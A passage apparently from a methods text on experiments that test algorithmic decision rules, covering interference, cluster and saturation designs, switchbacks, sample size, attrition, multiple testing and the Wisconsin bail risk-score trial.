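Imaginary applications have no real consequences for participants, so they may report what they would like to do. Payment can help if it depends on the choice being studied. Ebrahimi and colleagues paid $16 an hour regardless of the answers, in a survey that took about five and a half minutes, so some wrong answers may reflect low effort. Paying participants according to their plan's score would have given them a reason to do the arithmetic. The research pool in the ranking studies was a real reward, but a much smaller one than a job. Higher stakes could strengthen the effect, because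 applicants would have more reason to impress, or weaken it, because they would try harder to find out what the assessor actually rewards.

In an experiment with real payments, Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that telling people a prediction about themselves partly produced the predicted behaviour. The 566 participants played borrowers who received 30 units (worth $3) from an investor and could return any amount. Without a prediction, they returned 12.15 units on average. When they learned that a model had predicted they would return more than 10, and that the investor knew this, they returned 13.45. When the prediction was 10 or less and the investor had invested anyway, they returned 9.13.

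Bauer and Gill asked each borrower to decide how much to return under each of two possible predictions before learning which one the model had made, and then paid out according to the actual prediction. This let them compare how the same person reacted to both predictions without deceiving anyone, since the model makes only one prediction per person. However, considering the two predictions side by side may have led borrowers to exaggerate the difference in their responses.

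As Alekseev and Strobel (2026) note in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, economists generally don't deceive participants. One practical reason is that an information treatment has no effect unless participants believe what they read. This norm limits what researchers can test, because they can't tell a random half of borrowers that texts count if they don't. Bana and Boudreau could truthfully attribute the same process to either "the employer" or "an algorithm", because employers chose keywords and a search matched them to students' LinkedIn profiles. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the label. A keyword search is also much simpler than what many students probably imagined when they read "AI".

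Participants who guess the hypothesis are a bigger problem in some designs than in others. In Study 3 of Goergen and colleagues, people who faced both assessors changed their self-ratings by 0.48 points, whereas separate groups that each faced one assessor differed by 0.25 points. Seeing both versions may have shown people what the researchers were looking for. The 27% figure also comes from people who saw both. In three of the ranking studies, Goergen and colleagues asked participants what they thought the research was about, which identifies only those who are willing to say they guessed.

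Bana and Boudreau's field experiment largely avoids the problem because the students were looking at an ordinary job email. Alekseev and Strobel, however, describe a trade-off between realism and control. Studies in which AI is only a word in the instructions are cheap and easy to repeat, while studies of working systems in normal use are realistic but hard to control and replicate. The job emails provided a realistic setting, but the outcome was crude, since a click falls well short of an application.

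None of these experiments tracked how people's beliefs changed with experience. The listening sessions lasted ten minutes in total, and the students got one email. Someone who has sent 50 applications to AI assessors and discussed them with friends may have quite different ideas about what the assessors reward.

### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers now try out experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a person to the model, give it the experiment's instructions and record its answer. This costs far less than recruiting people.

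Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2025) used three models to repeat 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects, but only 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which one treatment changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were usually larger than the human ones. When the original study found no effect, the models still produced a significant one in 68 to 83% of cases. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) simulated particular people from their answers to a long survey. Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between the simulations and the real people was only about 0.2.

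Both teams used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so these figures may be out of date. But a strong tendency to find false effects is a serious flaw when the question is whether people respond to a rule at all. The models' exaggerated effects can also lead researchers to recruit too few participants for a real experiment. If a simulation gives a d of 0.4 and the true value is 0.2, the experiment will need four times as many participants as the simulation suggests.

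Simulated participants are still useful in a pilot for finding confusing instructions, comparing ten wordings of a notice, or checking whether a treatment gives away the study's hypothesis. They are less useful for measuring how hard it is to change a habit, because a model doesn't pay for calls or have friends to call. The people who guessed how Kenyans would change their phone habits badly underestimated how much harder it is to fake a call than a text. A model that learned about phone habits from people's writing may well make the same mistake.

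## Choosing whom to randomise, and how many

In the experiments on job applicants, one participant's answers had no effect on anyone else's result, but real applicants compete. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 places on a training course, and a researcher tells a random half of them what the selection rule rewards. Of the 50 who know the rule, 30 get in (60%), and of the other 50, 20 get in (40%), so the experiment shows an effect of 20 percentage points. But if the researcher had told all 100, 50 would have got in, the same number as if nobody had known.

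The 20 points correctly measure how much an applicant gains from knowing the rule when half of the others know it. An organisation deciding whether to publish its rule needs a different estimand, the difference in outcomes between everyone knowing the rule and nobody knowing it. Economists call this the total or global treatment effect, and here it is zero. The experiment misses it because telling one applicant the rule lowers another's chances, which is a form of interference.

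Interference can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender tells a random half of its borrowers that texts count in its algorithm, and they each send six more a week. If half of the other borrowers hear this from friends and do the same, the control group's average rises by three, and the experiment shows an effect of three instead of six.

### Randomising whole groups

The most common remedy is to randomise clusters, groups such as villages or local job markets whose members affect each other but have little effect on outsiders. Suppose 40 towns each have their own 100 applicants and 50 places, and the researcher explains the rule to everyone in 20 randomly chosen towns. In every town, half of the applicants get in, so the estimated effect on admission is correctly zero. Indonesia's poverty census used this design, varying its questions by province, so neighbours who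 discussed the form had usually answered the same one.

Randomising by town makes the estimates less precise, because the experiment now has 40 random draws instead of 4,000. The towns also have to be almost entirely separate, because interference returns if people who know the rule apply for places in the next town.

To measure the bias in practice, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, ran both designs at once on the rental site Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb raised the guest fee on some listings and lowered it on others, in a sample of 2.6 million. The researchers had grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search session. They randomised the fee separately for each listing in a random quarter of the clusters, and gave all the listings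 in a cluster the same fee in the others.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when the researchers randomised individual listings, but by only 0.277 when they randomised clusters. The second estimate is about 20% smaller, with a 95% margin of error of ±9 percentage points. This is probably because guests who saw both kinds of listing switched to the cheaper ones. Each switch counted twice, as a booking lost by an expensive listing and one gained by a cheap one, but guests could not switch this way if every listing had the higher fee.

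The 20% is a minimum because guests also compare listings in different clusters. Two earlier studies cited by Holtz and colleagues found that simple marketplace experiments could overstate effects by up to 100%. The bias should be larger where listings outnumber guests, since the less attractive listings then stay empty. The estimated bias was 29% in those places and 12% where demand was stronger, but the difference could be due to chance.

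Only about 21% of hosts had looked at a nearby competitor's listing in the month before the experiment, so hosts probably weren't reacting to each other. The interference came from guests choosing between listings. A platform that tests a new ranking rule on individual sellers also has interference, because one seller can move up the page only if another moves down.

### Varying the share of people treated

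Randomising whole clusters gives the total effect but doesn't show who gains and who loses. A two-stage design can show both. The researcher first randomly picks the share of people to treat in each cluster, then randomly picks the people. In the training-course example, the results would look like this.

| Share of applicants told the rule | Told applicants who get in | Untold applicants who get in | All applicants who get in |
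|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

In the towns where half of the applicants know the rule, those who know it come out 20 points ahead of those who don't. The untold applicants do 10 points worse than applicants in towns where nobody knows the rule, because others in their town know it. Telling everyone changes nothing overall, as the last column shows.

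Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to evaluate a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly selected that share of its eligible jobseekers for the programme. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But these gains faded and came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme therefore had very little net benefit, although an ordinary experiment would have made it look like a success.

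*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) explains that saturation designs, which vary the share of people treated in each cluster, include simpler designs as special cases. Giving every cluster the same share is the same as randomising individuals within clusters, and using only shares of 0 and 100% is the same as randomising clusters. Intermediate shares add information about spillovers but leave fewer clusters for each comparison. For example, 235 markets divided among five shares leave about 47 per share.

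To test for spillovers, researchers compare untreated people in clusters where different shares of people were treated. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests, valid even in small experiments, of whether spillovers are zero for everyone or smaller than some limit. The second kind of test is useful to an organisation that can tolerate a small spillover but not a large one.

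Online marketplaces can also randomise both customers and sellers, so that a new feature appears only when a treated customer looks at a treated listing. Comparing the four combinations of customer and listing shows some of the interference, but the researcher still has to choose how to combine them. In *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026) show in a mathematical model that the standard method overestimates small effects and their own underestimates them. The true effect in that model lies between the two estimates, so a platform could calculate both. This design only works for treatments that apply to a pair, such as a badge that a platform can hide from some customers. It would not work for telling applicants the selection rule, because they would know the rule whoever read their application.

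### Switching the rule over time

A platform that can't divide its users into separate groups can run what economists call a switchback experiment, putting everyone under the same rule and changing the rule at random times. An employer might toss a coin every Monday to decide whether to screen that week's applications with the old rule or the new one. Applicants in the same week face the same rule, so nobody has an advantage over a rival.

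An employer that chooses its screening rule by coin toss each week for 20 weeks may receive 1,000 applications a week, but it has made only 20 random assignments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) identifies this as a main weakness of the switchback design, since its precision depends on the number of assignments. Randomising daily would give 140 assignments, but the effects of one rule would be more likely to carry over into the next. Applicants who met the old rule on Monday may still be changing their CVs to suit it on Tuesday.

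The usual remedy for carry-over is to ignore data from the start of each block, known as the burn-in period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much this helps in systems where the influence of the past gradually fades. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. Without carry-over, it would require one four times as long. Well-chosen burn-in periods bring the requirement close to four times.

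But burn-in periods use up data, and the employer has to know how long the effects last. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that the lengths of the blocks and discarded periods determine how many random comparisons remain, regardless of the number of observations.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution with switchbacks where carry-over is large, switching is costly, the system changes fast, or users and regions interact in complex ways. Holtz and colleagues note that guests often return to Airbnb over days or weeks before they book, so they might see one fee on Monday and another on Friday.

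A more basic problem for research on behavioural responses is that people remember a rule after it is switched off. A lender can stop rewarding texts, but it can't make borrowers forget that it used to, so there is no control condition after the first week in which they learn the rule. Switchbacks therefore suit quick responses to something people see at the moment of choice, such as a price, but are a poor way to study the effect of publishing a formula.

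### When both rules learn from the same data

Rules that keep learning can interfere with each other even when users don't affect one another. Suppose a platform tests two recommendation algorithms on separate groups of users and retrains both every night on everyone's clicks. Each algorithm then learns from data the other generated. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

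An invented lending example shows how pooling records can reverse an experiment's result. Rule A lends only to the kinds of people who have repaid before, and earns 100 a month. Rule B also makes some trial loans to people with no record. These lose 10 a month but reveal that street vendors repay well, which is worth 20 a month. Rule B therefore earns 110 and is the better rule. In an experiment with pooled records, however, rule A also learns about the street vendors and lends to them without paying for the trial loans. It earns 120 to rule B's 110, so the lender wrongly chooses rule A. Once the lender uses rule A alone, the trial loans stop, and it no longer learns which new groups repay well.

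Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that such reversals happen in a standard model of learning by trial and error. Pooling data makes the worse algorithm look better than its rival if it is worse because it experiments too little, but the comparison still picks the better algorithm if the worse one experiments too much.

They also propose a check for companies that introduce a new algorithm gradually. If performance across *all* users falls as more of them move to the apparent winner, that algorithm is probably the worse one. In the lending example, moving customers to rule A would leave fewer trial loans for both rules to learn from.

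Brennan and colleagues found some evidence of this bias in an experiment on a large recommender system, which showed more recent content to users in a random quarter of countries. Users in the control countries also began to see more of it, and the increase was larger in countries whose viewing habits overlapped more with those of treated countries. This is probably because the shared model learned from the treated users which new items were popular. The researchers acknowledge that this is a before-and-after correlation, not a rigorous test.

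Pooling would also distort a test of gaming. If one group's rule rewards texts and the other's doesn't, half of the pooled records come from borrowers with no reason to inflate their texts. Retraining the first rule on these records would leave more weight on texts than if every borrower had been gaming it.

The obvious remedy is to train each rule only on data from its own group, but most algorithms get worse with less data, and the effect is larger in a small group than in a large one. If a new rule serves 5% of users and the old rule 95%, the new rule may do worse only because it had less data. Brennan and colleagues describe a fix in which the old rule serves a separate control group, also of 5%, and the other 90% of users are left out of the comparison. Both rules then have equally little data, though the shortage may not affect them equally. Randomising clusters of similar users avoids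 the shortage, but in the researchers' simulations it removed less of the bias and gave less precise estimates.

Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tried a compromise between pooling two models' training data and keeping it separate, at an advertising company that bids for space on websites and apps. Each model trains on its own records, plus those of the other model's records on which the two would have made similar decisions. In ten simulated runs, keeping the data separate reduced the distortion to about an eighth of what pooling caused. Adding the fifth of the other model's records on which both had chosen the same advertisement reduced it a little more.

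They then ran a live test for one advertiser. A reference model trained only on its own traffic paid an average of 19.58 per click in local currency. Models trained on pooled and on separate records paid about half as much, at 9.73 and 10.74. Two models trained on filtered records came closer to the reference, at 20.02 and 24.94. But the test lasted only three days, and the 95% range for the reference model alone runs from 13 to 32, so the ranking of the methods could easily be due to chance.

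### How many people an experiment needs

Random assignment can also show whether flagging people as high risk helps or harms them, which the employment office's records left open. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for this kind of performativity. The office would ignore its rule for a while, flag people by coin toss, and compare the outcomes of those flagged and those not. Some people who need help would miss out, so the office would want to flag at random for no longer than necessary.

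Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate the number of people needed in each group as

$$N = \chi^2_\delta \, \frac{2(p_0+p_1)-(p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of unflagged people with a given outcome, and $p_1$ is the share of flagged people with that outcome. $\chi^2_\delta$ is the critical value of the chi-squared test, which is 3.841 at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 10% of unflagged people and 15% of flagged people find a job within a month. The rates sum to 0.25 and differ by 0.05, so the fraction is 0.4375 / 0.005 = 87.5, and $N$ is about 336.

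Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives 336 people per group for a true difference of 5 points, which is too few. They derive the formula by calculating the test statistic from the results an average experiment would produce and setting it equal to the critical value. With 336 people per group, the observed difference has to be at least 5 points to count as significant. Since the true difference is also 5 points, about half of all such experiments will fall short by chance.

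An experiment's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The standard formula replaces 3.841, which is 1.96 squared, with $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.85. The extra 0.84 moves the expected result far enough above the threshold that only a fifth of experiments fall below it. This gives about 683 people per group, twice as many as before. The threshold is then about 3.5 points, below the true difference of 5.

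Low power also inflates significant estimates. With 336 people per group, only estimates above 5 points are significant, and these average about 7 points. An office that ran the experiment and got a significant result would probably overestimate the benefit of its flag by about 40%.

However many people an experiment includes, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of outcome rates that are too close to tell apart "regions of indistinguishability". The table shows where the region ends if 10% of unflagged people find a job, with their formula in the middle column and the standard one in the right column.

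| People per group | Smallest increase detected half the time | Smallest increase detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl ran into this problem with data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended clothes on the left, centre or right of the page. In the full data, position affected how often shoppers clicked on men's items (p = 0.014). But because clicks were rare and the effect was tiny, the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

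A null result may also mean that the flag helps some people and harms as many others, depending on how their caseworkers react to it. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out performativity of this kind. Estimating the flag's effect separately for each kind of caseworker would reveal it but require a much larger sample.

### Why clusters need more people

People in the same village or job market tend to have similar outcomes, so the fiftieth person from a village adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. For clusters of $m$ people, the researcher multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

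$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the employment office randomises local branches, each with 50 jobseekers, and the intracluster correlation $\rho$ is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the sample needed in each group rises from 683 people to about 1,352, or 28 branches. If $\rho$ is 0.1, each group needs 81 branches.

Adding people to each branch helps much less than adding branches. With 500 jobseekers in each branch and $\rho$ at 0.02, the office still needs 15 branches per group, and no number of jobseekers per branch would bring this below 14. With so few branches, the formula underestimates the number needed, so a careful researcher would add a few more. The office can estimate $\rho$ from its old records, because that requires only outcomes under the existing rule.

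Airbnb's experiment shows how clustering reduces precision. The part that randomised clusters had three times as many listings as the part that randomised individual listings, but almost the same standard error (0.012 against 0.013). By a rough calculation, each listing in the clustered part provided only about 40% as much information. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning the sample in two-stage experiments, which also have to estimate spillovers.

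### People who drop out

Experiments often lose participants, which is called attrition. If the office expects to lose a fifth of its participants, it can recruit 854 per group to end up with 683. This restores the precision, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the treatment affects who leaves, as the writing task in the study of AI assessors seems to have done.

Suppose the office assigns 1,000 people to each group and loses contact with 50 unflagged and 100 flagged people. Of the rest, 10% of unflagged and 15% of flagged people have found a job. If all of the missing unflagged people and none of the missing flagged people found one, the true rates are 14.5% for unflagged and 13.5% for flagged people, and the flag lowered employment by 1 point. In the opposite case, the rates are 9.5% and 23.5%, and the flag raised employment by 14 points. Losing 7.5% of the participants therefore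 leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

The economist David Lee proposed a narrower range in 2009. It assumes that the treatment may drive some people away but never keeps anyone who would otherwise have left. The researcher removes 50 people from the unflagged group, so that both groups have lost 100. Removing 50 who found a job lowers that group's rate to 5%, and removing 50 who didn't raises it to 10.6%. The effect among people who would have stayed either way is between 4.4 and 10 points. If the flag also persuaded some people to stay in touch, this range could be wrong.

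### Many outcomes and early looks

If a rule has 20 features, a researcher can test whether it changes 20 habits. If it changes none of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level. For the office's comparison of 10% with 15%, this would raise the required sample from 683 to about 1,300 per group.

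Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It suits a search for habits worth studying further. A single test of all the habits together is often better for finding out whether people respond to the rule at all. In Nairobi, such a test gave clear evidence of a response, although the estimates for individual habits did not. Researchers can also name one main outcome before the experiment starts, which leaves them less room to pick a favourable one afterwards.

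Checking the results early creates a similar problem. An estimate fluctuates as data come in, and each check gives it another chance to reach significance by luck. If a researcher checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, a treatment with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%.

Researchers who want to look at the results before an experiment ends can set stricter thresholds in advance. With five looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires an estimate at least 2.41 standard errors from zero each time, instead of 1.96, and a maximum sample about 23% larger for the same power. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method requires 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. It adds only about 3% to the maximum sample, but will stop an experiment at the first look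 only if the estimated effect is very large.

Even with a correct stopping rule, experiments that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, because they are disproportionately those in which chance inflated it. Stopping rules also usually assume that the effect stays the same throughout the experiment. If borrowers need a month to work out what a lender rewards, they will hardly respond in the first week, and a lender that sees no effect and stops then may wrongly conclude that borrowers won't game its rule.

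## Experiments in which a person makes the final decision

A credit formula can refuse a loan on its own, but a bail score goes to a judge, who may follow it, ignore it or react in a way nobody planned. This is a second behavioural response, separate from anything defendants do to get a better score. An accurate rule changes nothing if decision-makers ignore it, and it can do harm if it draws their attention to the wrong people. Liu and colleagues describe a Swiss pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool. Liu and colleagues also cite a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, which raised alerts for 18% of inpatients but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Doctors who get that many alerts may stop reading them.

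In these experiments, the researcher usually randomises whether the decision-maker sees the rule's output in a given case. When a judge sees a risk score, the researcher wants to measure its effect on the judge's decision and also on whether the defendant commits a crime months later. The second effect is smaller because the score changes only some decisions, and those decisions change only some defendants' behaviour. Suppose a score leads a judge to demand cash bail from an extra 10% of defendants, and cash bail stops 5% of those people from committing a new crime. The share of defendants who commit a new crime then falls by 0.1 × 0.05, or half a percentage point. If 27% would otherwise offend, the standard sample-size formula gives about 123,000 cases per group to detect that fall. Detecting the rise in cash bail from 25% to 35% of defendants takes only about 330 per group.

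### A risk score in Wisconsin bail hearings

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to test how an algorithmic risk score affected judges, who made the final decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported its design and early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and knew of no earlier real-world randomised trial of such a score's effect on judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same early data with a different method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

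Soon after an arrest, a judge in Dane County chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

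A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated scores for every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see or influence the numbers, so the assignment was close to random. In every case the judge also had a police affidavit and heard what the lawyers chose to mention, such as the defendant's job or family.

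The early data cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year after their first hearing in the trial. The percentages in the table come from the counts in the two papers.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |
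| Missed a court date | 29% | 30% |
| New crime | 28% | 27% |
| New violent crime | 5% | 6% |

The printout changed who got cash bail, though it hardly changed the overall share of cash bail decisions. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The score probably matters most when the judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in the county where the official called the choice a "close call" and followed the assessment.

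Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Cash bail fell from 21% to 16% among women and rose from 26% to 28% among men. But only 400 of the defendants were women, so the drop among them could easily be due to chance.

None of the changes in missed court dates or new crimes was statistically significant. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, covering the whole randomisation period and a two-year follow-up. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet the rate of new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it, and the number of days in jail before trial didn't change either.

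Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Cash bail also seems to have deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have changed little.

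The county ended the random comparison four years before the final report. According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), court staff were to print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020.

### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

A score could also help judges make better decisions without changing the crime rate much, for instance by sparing harmless people from cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call cash bail the right decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, and a signature bond the right decision for everyone else. A mistake shows up in the records when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, but not when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody sees what that person would have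 done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation still makes it possible to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score. Apart from chance, the two groups have the same share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Without the score, 52.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and committed no new crime, and with it 53.1% did. The share who got cash bail when they would have committed no new crime on a signature bond was therefore an estimated 0.7 points lower with the score. The researchers can estimate this difference even though they can't say how common unnecessary bail was in either group.

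Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% of defendants to 21.3%. Adding the two changes gives a reduction in mistakes of a little under 2 percentage points. This unadjusted estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the score may have improved the judge's decisions by as much as 9 points or worsened them by as much as 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and found no significant change in any of the three outcomes. These results provide no evidence that the score helped, though they are only weak evidence that it was useless.

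Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because a judge decided every case in the trial. Only the cases where the two disagree affect the comparison. In the group without printouts, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done if given one.

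Suppose that 20% of the 195 committed a new crime, a rate invented for illustration. The score was right about those 39 and the judge about the other 156, so the score made 117 more mistakes than the judge in this group. Even if it was right about all 89 of the others, it still made 28 more mistakes overall. If the rate was 40%, the score made only 39 more mistakes among the 195, and its overall total could be anywhere from 50 fewer than the judge's to 128 more. The data would then not show which made fewer mistakes. The range is narrower for the cases with printouts, because the judge overruled fewer recommendations of a signature bond and so fewer outcomes are missing.

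With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher. But this result depends heavily on treating an unnecessary cash bail as equal in harm to a violent crime. Only about 6% of the people with signature bonds committed a violent crime, so a rule that never required cash would be wrong in only about 6% of cases. The score was therefore bound to look worse, because it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge set it in 25%. A county that would accept 20 unnecessary bails to prevent one violent crime might rank the score and the judge differently. Researchers can use the method to repeat the comparison with other weights.

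The method can evaluate any rule that can be applied to the old cases, including rules that were not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to evaluate a large language model, which also did worse than the judge. The models available in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so this result is little evidence about current ones.

Imai and colleagues divide defendants into safe cases, who wouldn't offend either way, preventable cases, who would offend only if released, and risky cases, who would offend regardless. Ben-Michael and colleagues define cash bail as the right decision for both preventable and risky cases, although it prevents a crime only in the preventable ones. They chose this simpler definition because sorting defendants into the three types requires stronger assumptions, such as that the records contain everything the judge knew.

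Both papers assume that the printout affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. This is plausible because defendants may not know that the judge has a score. But a judge can also order supervision or drug tests, and if the printout changed those orders, some of its effect would not come through the bail decision the researchers measured. According to Griffin and colleagues, the prosecution and defence could also see the score, so the trial measured the printout's effect on the whole hearing.

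### How a trial can change the judge's reliance

Imai and colleagues also assume that a printout in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, because the same judge decides hundreds of cases and may form a habit. They treat the judge's reliance on the score as something the experiment's design can change.

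In their models, a judge who has no printout decides as usual. When a printout contradicts the judge's own view, the judge follows it with probability $J$. One version assumes that judges rely more on a score that they see more often:

$$J = b + a \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the share of the judge's cases so far that came with a score, $b$ is the judge's initial reliance on the score, and $a$ is how much familiarity adds to that reliance. In an invented example, judges set cash bail in 25% of cases and the score recommends it in 35%. A judge who always followed the score would set cash bail 10 percentage points more often, and one who followed it with probability $J$ would do so $10 \times J$ points more often. The table compares two trials with $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$.

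| Who gets the score | Share of cases with a score, s | Reliance, J | Measured effect on cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge, in half of their cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 points |
| Half of the judges, in all of their cases | 1 | 0.8 | 8 points |

Both trials score the same number of defendants. A county that plans to print the score for everyone needs the 8-point figure, but a trial that randomises cases within each judge's list gives 5 points. In general, the gap between the two figures is $a/2$ times the 10-point difference between the score's recommendations and the judge's usual decisions.

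A trial can also overestimate the effect of the full policy. Suppose judges tire of warnings and rely on the score less as the share of cases in which they have seen a high-risk prediction grows. Let reliance start at 0.5 and fall by 0.4 times that share, and let the score rate 40% of defendants as high risk. In the trial, judges see scores in half of the cases, so the share is 0.2 and reliance is 0.42. Under the full policy, they see scores in every case, so the share is 0.4 and reliance is 0.34. The trial measures an effect of 4.2 points, while the full policy would produce 3.4.

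The model's error rate affects how much decision-makers rely on it if they see its mistakes. Suppose a judge's reliance starts at 0.6 and falls by half the share of cases in which the judge has seen a wrong prediction. If the judge gets scores in half of the cases, reliance falls to 0.5 when 40% of predictions are wrong and to 0.575 when 10% are. A trial of an early, error-prone version would then understate the benefit of an improved one, even in the cases that both versions get right. This reasoning applies better to a doctor who learns within hours whether a patient has sepsis than to a judge, who learns outcomes months later and only for some defendants.

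Raji and Liu applied their models to the Wisconsin data with two or three imaginary judges and found that changing who got the scores could alter the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The imaginary judges were built to follow the models, and the data include only 154 non-white women. The exercise shows that the design could matter a great deal, but it gives no direct evidence that real judges behave as the models assume or that the design mattered in Dane County.

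Imai and colleagues tested whether printouts in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign that they did. Raji and Liu respond that this test couldn't have detected the habit they describe. The test reshuffles the order of the cases, but the judge still sees scores in half of them. After the first few dozen cases, the share of cases so far that came with scores barely changes, so the judge's reliance on scores barely changes either, and the test has almost no effect to detect.

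In Wisconsin, the judge disagreed with the score in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so the judge gave way in about a fifth of the disagreements. If reliance doesn't depend on exposure, showing a score in every case instead of half would leave disagreement at 24.5%. If it depends entirely on exposure, with $b$ at zero, reliance would double and disagreement would fall to about 19%. A trial that shows scores in half of the cases can't distinguish these two possibilities. Varying the share from judge to judge could, as in experiments that vary the share of people treated in each town. But the early Wisconsin data come from a single judge, according to Raji and Liu, and this comparison would need dozens.

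The practice and feedback that participants get may also shape the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of such experiments, found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether the way researchers run the studies partly explains this shortfall. People who see the correct answer after each case can learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Judges get little of this feedback, so a laboratory study that gives plenty may make a bail score look more useful than it would be in court.

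### Caseworkers in Fribourg

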